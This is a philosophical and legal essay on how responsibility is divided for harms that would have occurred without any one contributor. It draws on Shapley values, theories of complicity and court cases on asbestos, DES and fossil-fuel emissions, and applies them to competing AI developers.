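Under the same method, people still bear responsibility for a harm that would have happened without any one of them. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, a loss of 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual contribution is zero, because the others would have caused the same loss anyway, but each person's Shapley value is a loss of 1 million units.

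Using these portions to decide what to do can lead to worse choices. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can complete that project, which produces 15 units, or fund a separate one, which produces 10. A simple comparison of Shapley values still gives her 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so she would choose the worse outcome. One reply is that Alice should treat Bob's money as part of the circumstances, because he no longer has a decision to make. Her Shapley value for completing the project is then the full 15. This corrects her choice, but it makes Alice the only player, so the method becomes the counterfactual principle again.

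The philosopher Toby Ord suggested applying Shapley values only while the other agents' decisions are still "live". *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a forum post, builds on this and argues that large donors nearly always face live decisions by others. Even a donor who pays last this year affects what the others will do next year. Frontier developers probably influence each other in the same way, because they watch each other closely. But once a rival has published a model's weights, that decision is no longer live, because nobody can recall the model.

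The post illustrates the problem with three teams developing a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. The post warns that funders who used the lower figure might wrongly reject all three teams. A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will try. If the others might drop out after doing the same calculation, the team's figure should be higher.

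The commenter then gave an example in which Shapley values lead to overinvestment. In it, a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One team produces an expected net benefit of 2 units (a 50% chance of 8, minus 2). Two teams also produce 2, and three produce only 1, so the third team should not take part. But if all three are potential participants, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit after costs. If each team acts whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three will take part. The example casts doubt on Sempere's informal proof that people who each maximise Shapley value for money will also maximise the total.

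Another commenter argued that Shapley values are a way to assign credit afterwards, and that decisions should maximise expected good, using a careful forecast of how others will respond. The post's author conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited the post, but added that telling people to forecast better doesn't tell them how to cooperate. Both points seem correct. If a developer is deciding whether to leave the field and its exit wouldn't affect its rivals, leaving would reduce the risk by 2.88 points, not 29.76. But the 2.88 figure wouldn't help a regulator divide the cost of a disaster among the three developers.

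### Who counts as a player

Computing a Shapley value requires a list of players, and the choice of list can change the result a great deal. In Sempere's example, a government in India vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. With two players, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government consists of ten agencies, all of them necessary, there are eleven players, and the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 even though it sent the same reminders.

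The three developers' portions are just as sensitive to how the players are counted. Suppose that two of the developers merge but keep both projects running as before. The danger is unchanged, but there are now two players instead of three. The remaining developer's portion rises from 29.76 to 37.44 points, and the merged pair's falls from 59.52 to 51.84. Or suppose that the three stay separate but all depend on a single chipmaker, and the regulator adds it to the list of players. The chipmaker's portion is 61.92 points, and each developer's falls from 29.76 to 9.12. Few people would think that listing the chipmaker makes the developers two-thirds less responsible.

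New competitors also reduce a developer's share of responsibility. A lone developer is responsible for 72 points. Its share falls to 43.2 when one identical rival enters and to 29.76 when a second does, even though the developer has not made its own system safer. Parfit's view that people can act wrongly as members of a group does not have this effect, since the first two gunmen are just as guilty after a third joins them.

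The average also includes orders of entry that may never occur. Of a developer's 29.76 points, 24 come from the orders in which it enters first. A company that joined after two others were well established might reasonably object that it was never in that position. But if the regulator charged companies by their actual order of entry, latecomers would owe almost nothing, so every company would have a reason to wait. Averaging over the orders removes that advantage.

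### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes measuring an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. The measure doesn't divide a total, so if a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1, because each makes the difference. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. In the case of two simultaneous fatal bullets, each gunman has a degree of 1/2.

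These degrees measure how close an act came to being decisive, which is useful for saying more than whether the act was a cause. They aren't shares of a whole, because in the 6–5 election they add up to 6 rather than 1.

Degrees of responsibility also depend on what actually happened. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, Billy's throw has a degree of 0 in a model that records whose rock hit, even though his would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy's throw has a degree of 1/2 or 1, depending on which hypothetical changes the model allows. Similarly, if one developer's system caused a catastrophe, the developer's rivals would have a degree of 0, however close they were to building something just as dangerous.

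Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame to judge people by what they knew beforehand. It is roughly the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected its act to have. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Under the version that gives Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1, each of the three developers has a degree of blame equal to its chance of being the one whose system causes the catastrophe. That chance is 0.2976, the same as its Shapley value.

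Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and the agent's alternatives out of their definitions of responsibility and blame, though they accept that moral judgement seems to need both. Their example is President Truman, whom they consider, under those definitions, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

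## Taking part in a harm without making a difference to it

In February 1945 about 8,000 Allied airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden, and the firestorm killed tens of thousands of people. With so many planes, the city would have burned much the same without any one of them, so each airman's counterfactual contribution was close to zero. Dividing the deaths equally gives a handful per airman, but that number doesn't describe anything a particular airman did. Yet most people think the men who flew over Dresden that night bear some responsibility for the deaths, unlike men who stayed at home.

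### Acting on a shared plan

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) bases the airman's responsibility on his intention to do his part in a joint project, the raid. Kutz calls this a participatory intention, and holds that anyone who acts on one is accountable in some form for what the group does, even if their own part changes nothing.

The words "in some form" matter because Kutz distinguishes what people do directly from what they do as participants, and thinks the right response depends on how the agent, the victims and the onlookers are related. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post, suggests that nobody should accuse an individual airman of homicide for the Dresden firestorm, but that he has a permanent moral connection to it and owes regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. There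 would be something wrong with a veteran who said he didn't care because he hadn't affected the number killed. That seems right, and it is hard to explain with marginal accounting.

Nefsky objects that Kutz's account doesn't give people a good reason to act beforehand. In Parfit's example, donors each add a pint of water to a cart for thirsty men, and a single pint is too little for any of the men to notice. Kutz could tell a reluctant donor that adding his pint would be doing his part to relieve their thirst. But if the pint is useless, it's hard to see why adding it counts as doing his part. And if it counts because it expresses concern, he could keep his water and hold up a sympathetic banner instead. This is a good objection to using Kutz's account to decide what to do, but it does little to excuse the airmen.

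A bigger problem here is that many collective harms involve no shared plan. The trawler crews who fished for cod off Newfoundland were each just trying to catch fish. They had no joint plan to destroy the stock, and one fewer trawler would not have saved it. Competing AI developers are similar, since each would be glad if the others failed. Kutz's account therefore doesn't make one developer accountable for what the whole industry does.

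It does apply inside a firm, where the engineer who trains a model and the manager who sells it both intend to do their part in bringing it to market. It also applies to two firms that build a model together. An employee who cares only about her salary is a harder case, because she may not think of the firm's project as hers. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* argues that she may still be complicit through the job itself, because her professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation.

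Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle to cover people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, whether or not they causally contribute to it. The wider principle could cover both the trawlers and rival developers. But if participation requires neither a shared plan nor an effect, it is hard to say what it does require. A skipper who fished all year and caught nothing probably took part in the overfishing, but it's much less clear whether the man who painted his boat did.

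### Firms, industries and random collections

A firm also differs from an industry because the firm may itself be an agent. The philosopher Peter French distinguished two kinds of group, aggregates and conglomerates. An aggregate, as Pfeiffer (1990) explains, is a collection whose identity changes whenever its membership does, such as a mob or a teenage gang. A conglomerate is an organisation that can remain the same while people come and go. French thought a corporation could be a moral person in its own right, but a lynch mob could not.

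Christian List and Philip Pettit, who defend the idea of group agents, point out that an organised group can reach a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose a developer's three directors agree to release a model only if its tests are reliable and its safeguards work. One director thinks both conditions are met, another trusts only the tests, and the third trusts only the safeguards. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one, so the firm releases the model even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Each director may have voted honestly and carefully, and the fault may lie in how the firm makes decisions.

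According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, critics of collective blame hold that only individual human beings can be morally responsible, which rules out firms. Even if French, List and Pettit are right that firms can be morally responsible, their arguments don't apply to an industry, which has no board and no procedure for making decisions.

Virginia Held argued that an unorganised group, which she called a random collection, can sometimes be responsible without any such procedure. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* discusses her view using a case where passengers see someone being abused. Nobody can fairly blame a passenger for not stepping in alone, but a few of them could obviously stop the abuse with a little organisation. If they all sit still, we would blame each of them for not trying to gather the others. Held thought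 we would also blame the collection itself for failing to act as a group.

Radenovic (2024) recounts that by 1998 Held considered states and corporations among the first candidates for group responsibility, and thought the responsibility of a random gathering would be distributed among its members. Radenovic calls that wording careless, because people who calmly watch someone drown don't divide the responsibility between them. Ten onlookers who could each have thrown a rope are not each a tenth as guilty as a lone onlooker would have been. The Shapley value had a similar problem, because everyone else's share shrank when new competitors entered the field.

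Frontier developers are not an organised group, but there are only a few of them, and they know a good deal about one another's plans. That makes it easier to blame them for failing to organise than to blame thousands of scattered consumers for the same failure. It doesn't settle what they ought to organise.

### Contributing to somebody else's wrong

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) treat complicity as knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, which doesn't require joining in it. In their 2017 précis of the book, they distinguish complicity from two other kinds of involvement. People who literally cooperate in a wrong are all principals, and each is fully responsible for the outcome. Someone who merely pardons a past wrong contributes nothing to it, so he isn't complicit even if he deserves criticism for something else.

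They grade an accomplice's blame by four factors:

- how bad the principal wrong is (BF);
- how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, which depends on whether he acted voluntarily and whether he knew, or should have known, that he was contributing and that the act was wrong (RF);
- how large his contribution was or might have been (CF);
- how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose (SP).

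*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula for an accomplice's blameworthiness as (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP), where RF is the accomplice's responsibility, BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is the accomplice's contribution to it, and SP is the extent to which the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but her blame is zero because her responsibility is zero.

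Suppose a data-centre company knowingly rents computers to a reckless AI developer. On an invented scale, let the developer's wrong have a badness of 100, the company's responsibility be 1 and its contribution 0.3. The company only wants the rent, so its shared purpose is 0. Its score is 1 × 100 × 0.3, or 30. If it also approved of the recklessness, a shared purpose of 10 would raise its score to 40.

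An accomplice can be more to blame than the person who does the deed. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and he does. Jim did something worse than Sam did, but he acted under duress and Sam didn't, so they think Sam, the accomplice, is more to blame. An accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how much the person who commits it is to blame.

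The formula helps less with the argument that somebody else would have done it. Suppose ten other companies were ready to rent the developer the same computers. If we measure contribution counterfactually, the company's contribution falls from 0.3 to about 0, and its score also falls to about 0. If we measure it by what the company actually supplied, neither number changes. Lepora and Goodin include acts that might have contributed causally and exclude those that never could, so the company is still complicit by their criterion. But that criterion doesn't determine which number to use, so the dispute about marginal accounting remains.

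This account applies more easily to suppliers and investors than to rivals. A developer doesn't become complicit in a competitor's recklessness just by being in the same industry. It might become complicit if it published a dangerous technique that it knew the competitor would misuse, or perhaps if it knowingly set a pace that pushed others into skipping safety tests. Neither case would require a shared plan, but someone else would have to be doing wrong.

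Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to wrongdoing is wrong in itself but can still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Aid workers who compromise with militias to reach their patients may be in that position. A developer could likewise admit to complicity and still argue that it should take part, but it would have to show that the good was real and that there was no way to achieve it with less wrongdoing.

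### Helping without making a difference

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed a simpler kind of participation that needs no special intention. On their view, you take part in causing an outcome if you add to its cause, such as the greenhouse gases in the air, and enough others do too. Their definition would cover competing firms.

Nefsky argues that the simple view covers far too much. Two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each. One passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, which buys three bars. If a third person adds a quarter, the total is $15.25, which still buys three. On the simple view, she has taken part in feeding the hikers and so had a moral reason to add the quarter, even though it was no use to anyone.

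Nefsky herself thinks an act can be useful without making a difference. In her 2016 essay *The Problem of Collective Impact*, she considers someone voting for Hillary Clinton in that year's American election. The voter probably doesn't imagine that Clinton will win by one vote. She sees her ballot as a small but real bit of progress towards a victory, and Nefsky thinks the voter is getting something right.

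Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* describes Nefsky's condition for helping as having two parts. The act must be able to be part of what causes the outcome. When the agent acts, it must also still be possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act that way. For example, suppose a driver whose parking meter is paid until six adds more money, although parking is free after six. When the police come by, they see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her extra coins played a causal role, but they didn't help, because she was never going to get a ticket for lack of money.

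Nefsky's condition separates the useless quarter from a vote, but Fanciullo doubts that it captures the right difference. If a machine will pour either 9,999 pints or none into the water cart, your pint seems pointless in both cases. Yet the men might stay thirsty for lack of water, so the condition appears to imply that your pint could help.

She could reply that only a lack of acts counts, and a machine doesn't act. Fanciullo replaces the machine with 9,999 separate machines, each exactly as likely to add a pint as one of the human donors was. Her reply implies that your pint is useless when the others would come from machines but useful when they would come from people, even though the water does the same thing. He also imagines people who refuse to give but may slip on a wet floor and spill their pints into the cart. Those spills count as acts, so your pint becomes useful again. It is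 hard to believe that so much depends on how the other pints get into the cart. The argument from expected effects avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities.

Even so, Nefsky's distinction between open and closed cases is useful for firms. If Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine to top up the cart, the case is closed, and on her account nobody has a reason to add a pint. A developer that says restraint is pointless is in effect claiming that its own case is closed. If dangerous systems might still fail to spread because enough developers held back, the case is open, and one developer's restraint could help even if it wouldn't determine the outcome.

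Nefsky thinks the resulting duties are what Kant called imperfect. People should refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but no particular Sunday drive has to be wrong. This is sensible advice for motorists, but it doesn't suit a developer that makes a few enormous decisions a year, because any one release could do much of the harm.

### Duties without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that obligations of justice come from the social processes that connect people, rather than from political institutions. The Carnegie Council's summary of a talk she gave contrasts her social connection model with a liability model, which looks for the people directly responsible. Under Young's model, responsibility is essentially shared, and assigning it doesn't require isolating a culprit. Her best-known example is the sweatshop.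 Under her model, a clothing brand and its customers can have a duty to help change conditions in the factories without anyone proving that a particular shirt made them worse.

Competing firms easily fall under this model, since it requires neither a common plan nor a measurable difference to the harm. Bziuk (2025), in *Can business corporations be legally responsible for structural injustice?*, applies it to Shell's connection to climate change and proposes that courts could help put such political responsibilities into practice. It is difficult to decide where responsibility stops, because an AI developer's customers, chip suppliers and shareholders are also connected to the harm, and we can't determine from connection alone how much each of them should do.

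Young's forward-looking model can also let the guilty off too lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model gives too little weight to Americans' collective guilt for re-electing George W. Bush and so choosing to prolong the war in Iraq. Similarly, a firm that had hidden a dangerous fault would presumably rather discuss everyone's shared duties than its own guilt. The model works best alongside blame, for the harm that remains after we have dealt with the people who plainly did wrong.

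### George the chemist

Bernard Williams invented a good test case for this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

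According to Florida International University's lecture notes on Williams, utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall results, implies that George should accept the job. Williams thought something was wrong with this. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates two complaints. The first is that utilitarianism makes George responsible for too much, because it holds him responsible for what the other chemist will do. The second, which Williams stressed more, is that George can't think this way and keep his integrity.

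The utilitarian's best reply is to point to the victims. Suppose George's work would eventually lead to 10 deaths and the zealous chemist's to 15. If George refuses, five more people die and his children are worse off. His refusal would keep his own hands clean, but that would be little comfort to those five. Aid organisations face the same temptation to put their own moral purity ahead of the people affected, which a 2018 paper by Buth and colleagues calls moral narcissism.

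A utilitarian who dislikes this conclusion might look for more remote effects, such as the misery George would feel in the job or the precedent he would set. These could change a close decision, but they are unlikely to outweigh five lives. And if taking the job is right, George's guilt is mistaken, so it's odd to let it decide the matter.

Williams later answered the charge of self-indulgence by pointing out that a person who refuses need not be thinking about himself; George may be thinking about nerve gas. We don't usually call a soldier vain for refusing to torture a prisoner, even if he knows that someone else will do it. This is a fair defence of George's motives, but it doesn't show that he should refuse when more people would die as a result. Not wanting to participate seems to be a real reason to refuse, but one with limited weight. It could justify George in turning down the job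 if the other chemist would do about the same damage as he would, but refusing becomes much harder to defend the more extra damage the other chemist would do.

The accounts of participation disagree about George. For Kutz, he would be joining the laboratory's project and would be accountable for it. Lepora and Goodin could say that he should take the job and would still be complicit, though perhaps less so because his family's need leaves him little choice. Nefsky treats his case as a separate problem, because the harm is inevitable and his staying out can't help prevent it. But she doesn't think inevitability always removes the reason to stay out. In Parfit's case of the torturers, she finds it intuitive that the last torturer has at least some reason not to turn the dial, even if the victims' full agony is already certain.

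George's version of the replacement argument is also unusually good, because there is one vacancy and by filling it he would keep out a worse chemist. But a developer that enters the market usually adds a laboratory without replacing any of its rivals'.

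## How courts treat the defence that others would have caused the harm

George could point to a specific rival for the job. Defendants in court usually have weaker evidence about what would have happened without them, but many also argue that others would have caused the harm, and judges have to decide whether that excuses them from paying.

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must prove that she would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's breach of duty. This but-for test is counterfactual contribution plus a standard of proof. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips explained that the claimant need only show that the breach more likely than not caused the damage. He accepted that some defendants therefore pay for damage they didn't cause, while others pay nothing for damage they did cause.

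The but-for test fails when a harm is overdetermined. Suppose two careless campers light fires on opposite sides of a farmhouse. The fires merge and burn the house down, though either would have done so alone. Each camper can correctly say that the house would have burned without his fire. Under the test, neither caused the loss, so the owner gets nothing, although she could have recovered the full value of the house if just one camper had been careless.

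### Two fires

Many legal theorists prefer the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an act is a cause of a harm if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea, and Richard Wright named it in the 1980s.

To test whether the first camper's fire was a cause, we list that fire, the dry timber, the wind and the absence of anyone to put the fire out. Together, these conditions were enough to burn the house down. Without the fire, the others would not have been enough, so the fire was necessary to that set and counts as a cause. The second fire doesn't change this result because it isn't on the list. Listing the second fire in place of the first shows that it was a cause too.

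The test also works for contributions too small to do the damage alone. Suppose three smaller fires merge, and any two would have been enough to do the damage. Removing one fire changes nothing, but each is a necessary part of a pair that would have been enough, so all three are causes. Factories that pollute a river together are often in this position.

A set can include only conditions that actually existed. If the first fire destroys the house at noon and the second arrives at one o'clock, the second isn't a cause, because any set that included it would also need the house to be standing at one, and it wasn't. If the second camper never lights a fire, but would have lit one if the first hadn't, there is no second fire to include in a set, and the first camper alone caused the loss.

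This last version is the closest to the replacement argument, since a rival that would have stepped in is like a fire that nobody lit. Parfit's test of the smallest group works poorly for a killer whose backup never needed to shoot, but under NESS the killer's shot is plainly the cause. NESS settles only causation, so it doesn't determine whether an act was wrong or how two campers should divide the damages. It also doesn't help an owner who can't find out which fire reached her house.

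### Employers who may each have caused a disease

English judges faced that last problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes in nearly all cases. The House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) concerned three workers. One, Mr Matthews, had spent four years around asbestos-covered boilers at one company's factory and five or six weeks at another's, where workers made pipes from asbestos. A third employer, which he could no longer sue, had exposed him in the 1960s. The two companies he sued admitted that they had broken their duty to him and that asbestos had caused his illness. But nobody could tell whose asbestos dust had caused it, so the Court of Appeal held that he had failed to prove his case against either company.

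This differs slightly from the campers' case, because each camper's fire was certainly big enough to burn the house down, while one company's dust may have had nothing to do with the disease. The House of Lords nevertheless allowed all three appeals, holding it enough that each employer had materially increased the risk by breaching its duty.

Lord Bingham admitted that the rule could make an employer pay for harm it hadn't caused, but he thought it would be much more unjust to leave the victims with nothing. He added that under the ordinary test an employer could make itself immune to mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom earlier employers had already exposed to asbestos. This is a strong objection to letting wrongdoers escape liability by blaming each other, because each would be less likely to be held liable as their number grew.

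The exception is narrow. In the earlier case of *Wilsher*, a baby developed an eye disease after a doctor negligently gave him too much oxygen, but there were four other possible causes and the claim failed. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Hoffmann explained in the House of Lords that the difference is that the exception requires the rival cause to have worked in the same way as the defendant's. So it covers a disease that either of two sources of asbestos dust might have caused, but would not cover a lung cancer that either asbestos or smoking might have caused. If the mechanism is the same, it doesn't matter whether the other source was another wrongdoer, a law-abiding firm or the victim himself.

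Mr Barker's case also raised the question of how much each employer should pay. He had worked with asbestos for six weeks in 1958 at a company that later became insolvent, for about six months in 1962 at a company that became Corus, and for at least three short periods as a self-employed plasterer, when he didn't protect himself. The lower courts made Corus pay all the damages, less 20% for Barker's own carelessness.

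They were following the ordinary rule of joint and several liability, which makes everyone who caused an indivisible injury liable for the whole of it. Lord Justice Devlin had illustrated the rule with four men who independently hit someone, one after another. The victim goes into shock and loses a month's wages. Each attacker owes him the full amount and must seek any contribution from the others.

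Lord Hoffmann thought the rule was fair to people who had caused an injury but not to people who only might have. He proposed treating the damage as the risk that each employer had created. Unlike a disease, a risk can be divided, just as someone who buys a book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one. The House of Lords accepted this, so each employer became liable only for its share of the risk. If the three identical developers in the earlier example had caused a disaster and nobody knew whose system was to blame, this approach would make each liable for a third of the damage, the same share that the Shapley value gives.

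Lord Hoffmann's rule can greatly reduce what a victim's family receives. In another of the appeals, two insolvent employers with insolvent insurers accounted for 83.22% of the time a Mr Patterson spent inhaling asbestos. If his family's damages were £100,000, the two solvent employers would owe the full £100,000 under the ordinary rule but only £16,780 under Lord Hoffmann's.

Parliament disliked this result and restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma in the same year. As the UK Supreme Court later summarised the law, each person who has wrongly exposed a victim to a significant quantity of asbestos is liable for the whole disease. In *Sienkiewicz* the employer's dust had added 18% to the victim's exposure from the general atmosphere. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, there was roughly a 15% chance that the employer's dust caused the disease, yet the Court of Appeal had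 held the employer liable. For other diseases, courts could still divide the damages. The trial judge did so in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks*, a cancer case the Court of Appeal decided in 2016, charging each defendant for the risk it had added.

The share that an employer like Corus owed therefore changed twice within a few years, although nothing about its conduct in 1962 had changed. Judges have heard both sides of these arguments many times, in cases with real victims, and they rarely let wrongdoers escape liability by blaming one another. That is evidence about moral responsibility, but it isn't proof, because judges also have to consider which defendants are solvent and what a claimant can reasonably prove. Neither has much to do with how guilty anyone is.

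### Liability by market share

The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned a daughter who developed cancer because her mother had taken the drug DES. Over 24 years, 300 manufacturers had sold DES, and it was often impossible to discover which had made the pills a particular mother took. The court ruled by four votes to three that the daughter could recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

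Redemann (1980), in *Manufacturers' Liability Based on a Market Share Theory*, explains that a market-share claim requires a fungible product, meaning that one company's version is interchangeable with another's. The companies being sued must also together have made a substantial part of it. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California court made each manufacturer liable only for its own share, so that a small company wouldn't have to pay the whole judgment just because it was solvent.

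The rule is inaccurate in any one case but should be about right over many. Suppose DES injured 1,000 daughters and one company had made 20% of the pills. It probably injured about 200 of them, but nobody knows which. If it pays 20% of the damages in all 1,000 cases, it pays about as much as it would have paid for those 200.

This depends on the pills being equally dangerous. If they aren't, the makers of safer pills pay for damage that other companies' pills did, which is the usual problem with dividing a harm by output.

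### Coal from another mine

The disputes over asbestos and DES were about who had caused an injury that had already happened. In climate cases, companies more often argue about the future, saying that if they don't sell the fuel, somebody else will.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), the New South Wales Land and Environment Court had to decide whether a company could open a coal mine in the state, mainly to supply steelmakers. The mine and the burning of its coal would emit at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over the life of the project. The court held that it didn't matter if this was a small fraction of the world's emissions, because many small sources together cause climate change.

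The company's expert argued that the emissions would happen anyway, because if steelmakers couldn't buy enough Australian coal, investors would fund new mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. *Gloucester Resources case*, a web page about the litigation, calls this the "drug dealers defence".

The court thought the prediction was unproven. India had imposed a tax on coal and was planning far more renewable energy, so it might not approve a replacement mine. A refusal in Australia might even encourage developing countries to refuse new mines of their own, rather than fill the gap as the replacement argument assumes.

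The court also drew on an American decision, *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management* (2017). A federal agency had approved an expansion of coal mining because it assumed that other suppliers would replace every tonne if it refused. The appeals court called this irrational and contrary to the basic principles of supply and demand. If a large amount of coal leaves the market, the price tends to rise and customers buy less. Suppose that for every 100 tonnes a mine leaves in the ground, other mines dig 80 more. The mine's counterfactual contribution is then 20 tonnes, not the zero implied by the agency's assumption.

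So far, this reasoning is careful marginal accounting. But the Australian court also said the company's argument was logically flawed, because if a mine's environmental impact is unacceptable, it remains so even if a hypothetical mine might have had the same impact.

This second argument was especially important because another of the court's findings weakened its first. The court found that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet the demand for this type of coal. It used that finding to show that steelmakers didn't need the new mine and that mining was unlikely to move abroad. But if those other mines would have sold steelmakers nearly as much coal in its place, most of the emissions from burning the coal would have occurred anyway. The evidence for replacement was therefore stronger than the court implied when it criticised the expert, though the replacement coal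 would have come from Australia rather than India.

The "logical flaw" is also not decisive, because someone who measures a mine's impact by the difference it makes will deny that the impact was ever unacceptable. A better defence of the court is that planning authorities decide case after case. If an authority approves one mine because a second would replace it, it has to approve the second because a third would, and so on until it has approved them all.

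The decision is a weaker precedent than it is reputed to be. The mine's emissions were one reason for refusing it, but the court would have refused it for its planning, visual and social impacts alone.

### Shell and the fuel that others would sell

The Dutch government had already made a similar argument in *Urgenda*, a case the NSW Land and Environment Court discussed at length. It argued that Dutch emissions were tiny and that it couldn't solve climate change by itself. The Hague Court of Appeal replied in 2018 that every state could then excuse itself by pointing to the others, and that nobody could sue them all in one Dutch court. It added that causation matters less when a claimant wants an order rather than damages, and that a real risk of the danger is enough for an order.

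Six years later, however, in November 2024, the same Court of Appeal annulled an order against Shell. In a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, a lower court had ordered the company in 2021 to cut its emissions by a net 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. According to TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell*, the appeal court held that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions, but that climate science doesn't yet support a specific percentage for an individual company.

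It also held that an order to cut the emissions from customers' use of Shell's products by a particular percentage would be ineffective, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and competitors would take over that trade. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, made the broader claim that a ruling wouldn't reduce overall demand for products such as petrol and diesel (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

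The Dutch court's version of the argument is more convincing than Gloucester Resources' because it concerns fuel that somebody else has already produced. If Shell stops reselling a tanker of diesel, the diesel still exists and another trader can buy it. It is much less obvious that competitors would replace oil from a field that Shell decided not to drill. Gloucester Resources' argument had the same weakness, since it depended on another company mining more coal.

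The court's decision also left Shell's duty in place. The prospect of other sellers undermined only the proposed remedy. A judge who thinks an order would achieve nothing has good reason not to make it, whoever is to blame for the present situation.

Milieudefensie appealed, and the Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026, according to Milieudefensie (2026). The Supreme Court checks whether the lower court applied the law correctly and explained its factual findings adequately, so a finding about how fuel traders would behave may be hard to overturn. The legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (Chambers, 2026) predicted that the court's Advocate General would give advice between October 2026 and March 2027, and that the court would rule in the second or third quarter of 2027. The case was still pending on 13 October 2026, according to *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), which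 was published on a website critical of Shell.

In its final written arguments, Milieudefensie accused Shell of contradicting itself. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, a Dutch article that gives the group's side, Shell warned that a forced cut would endanger the energy supply but also argued that a cut would have no effect because other companies would sell the oil and gas instead. Shell could perhaps reconcile these claims by replying that the replacements would come late or from unreliable countries. But to the extent that a cut caused a shortage, other companies would not have replaced Shell's oil and gas, and the cut would reduce emissions.

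A Paris court has since ruled the other way. On 25 June 2026 it held that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce by burning its oil and gas, according to Sarliève (2026) in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* Milieudefensie says that TotalEnergies had also argued that such an obligation would be ineffective, and that the judges rejected the argument.

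### A share of 0.38%

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who owns property 25 kilometres from a glacial lake in the Andes, feared that melting ice would cause a flood. He sued the German energy company RWE for part of the cost of protecting his property. According to the law firm Ashurst, he put RWE's share of all global industrial carbon dioxide emissions at 0.38%. If the protection cost $1 million, that share would be $3,800. Clean Energy Wire notes that the percentage was his own side's estimate, and Heuking's *ESG* (2025) gives about 0.5% since industrialisation began.

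Lliuya would have had little chance under the but-for test, since the danger from the lake would be nearly the same if RWE had never existed. He relied instead on a section of the German Civil Code that lets owners act against anyone who is about to interfere with their property. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that the person responsible must pay to remove the interference, even if they were not at fault.

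The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed Lliuya's claim on 28 May 2025, after almost ten years of proceedings. It did so because, after hearing from an expert it had appointed, it found no imminent danger to his property. The size of RWE's share was not a reason for the dismissal. According to RWE (2025), Lliuya couldn't show a serious threat of damage from a flood wave.

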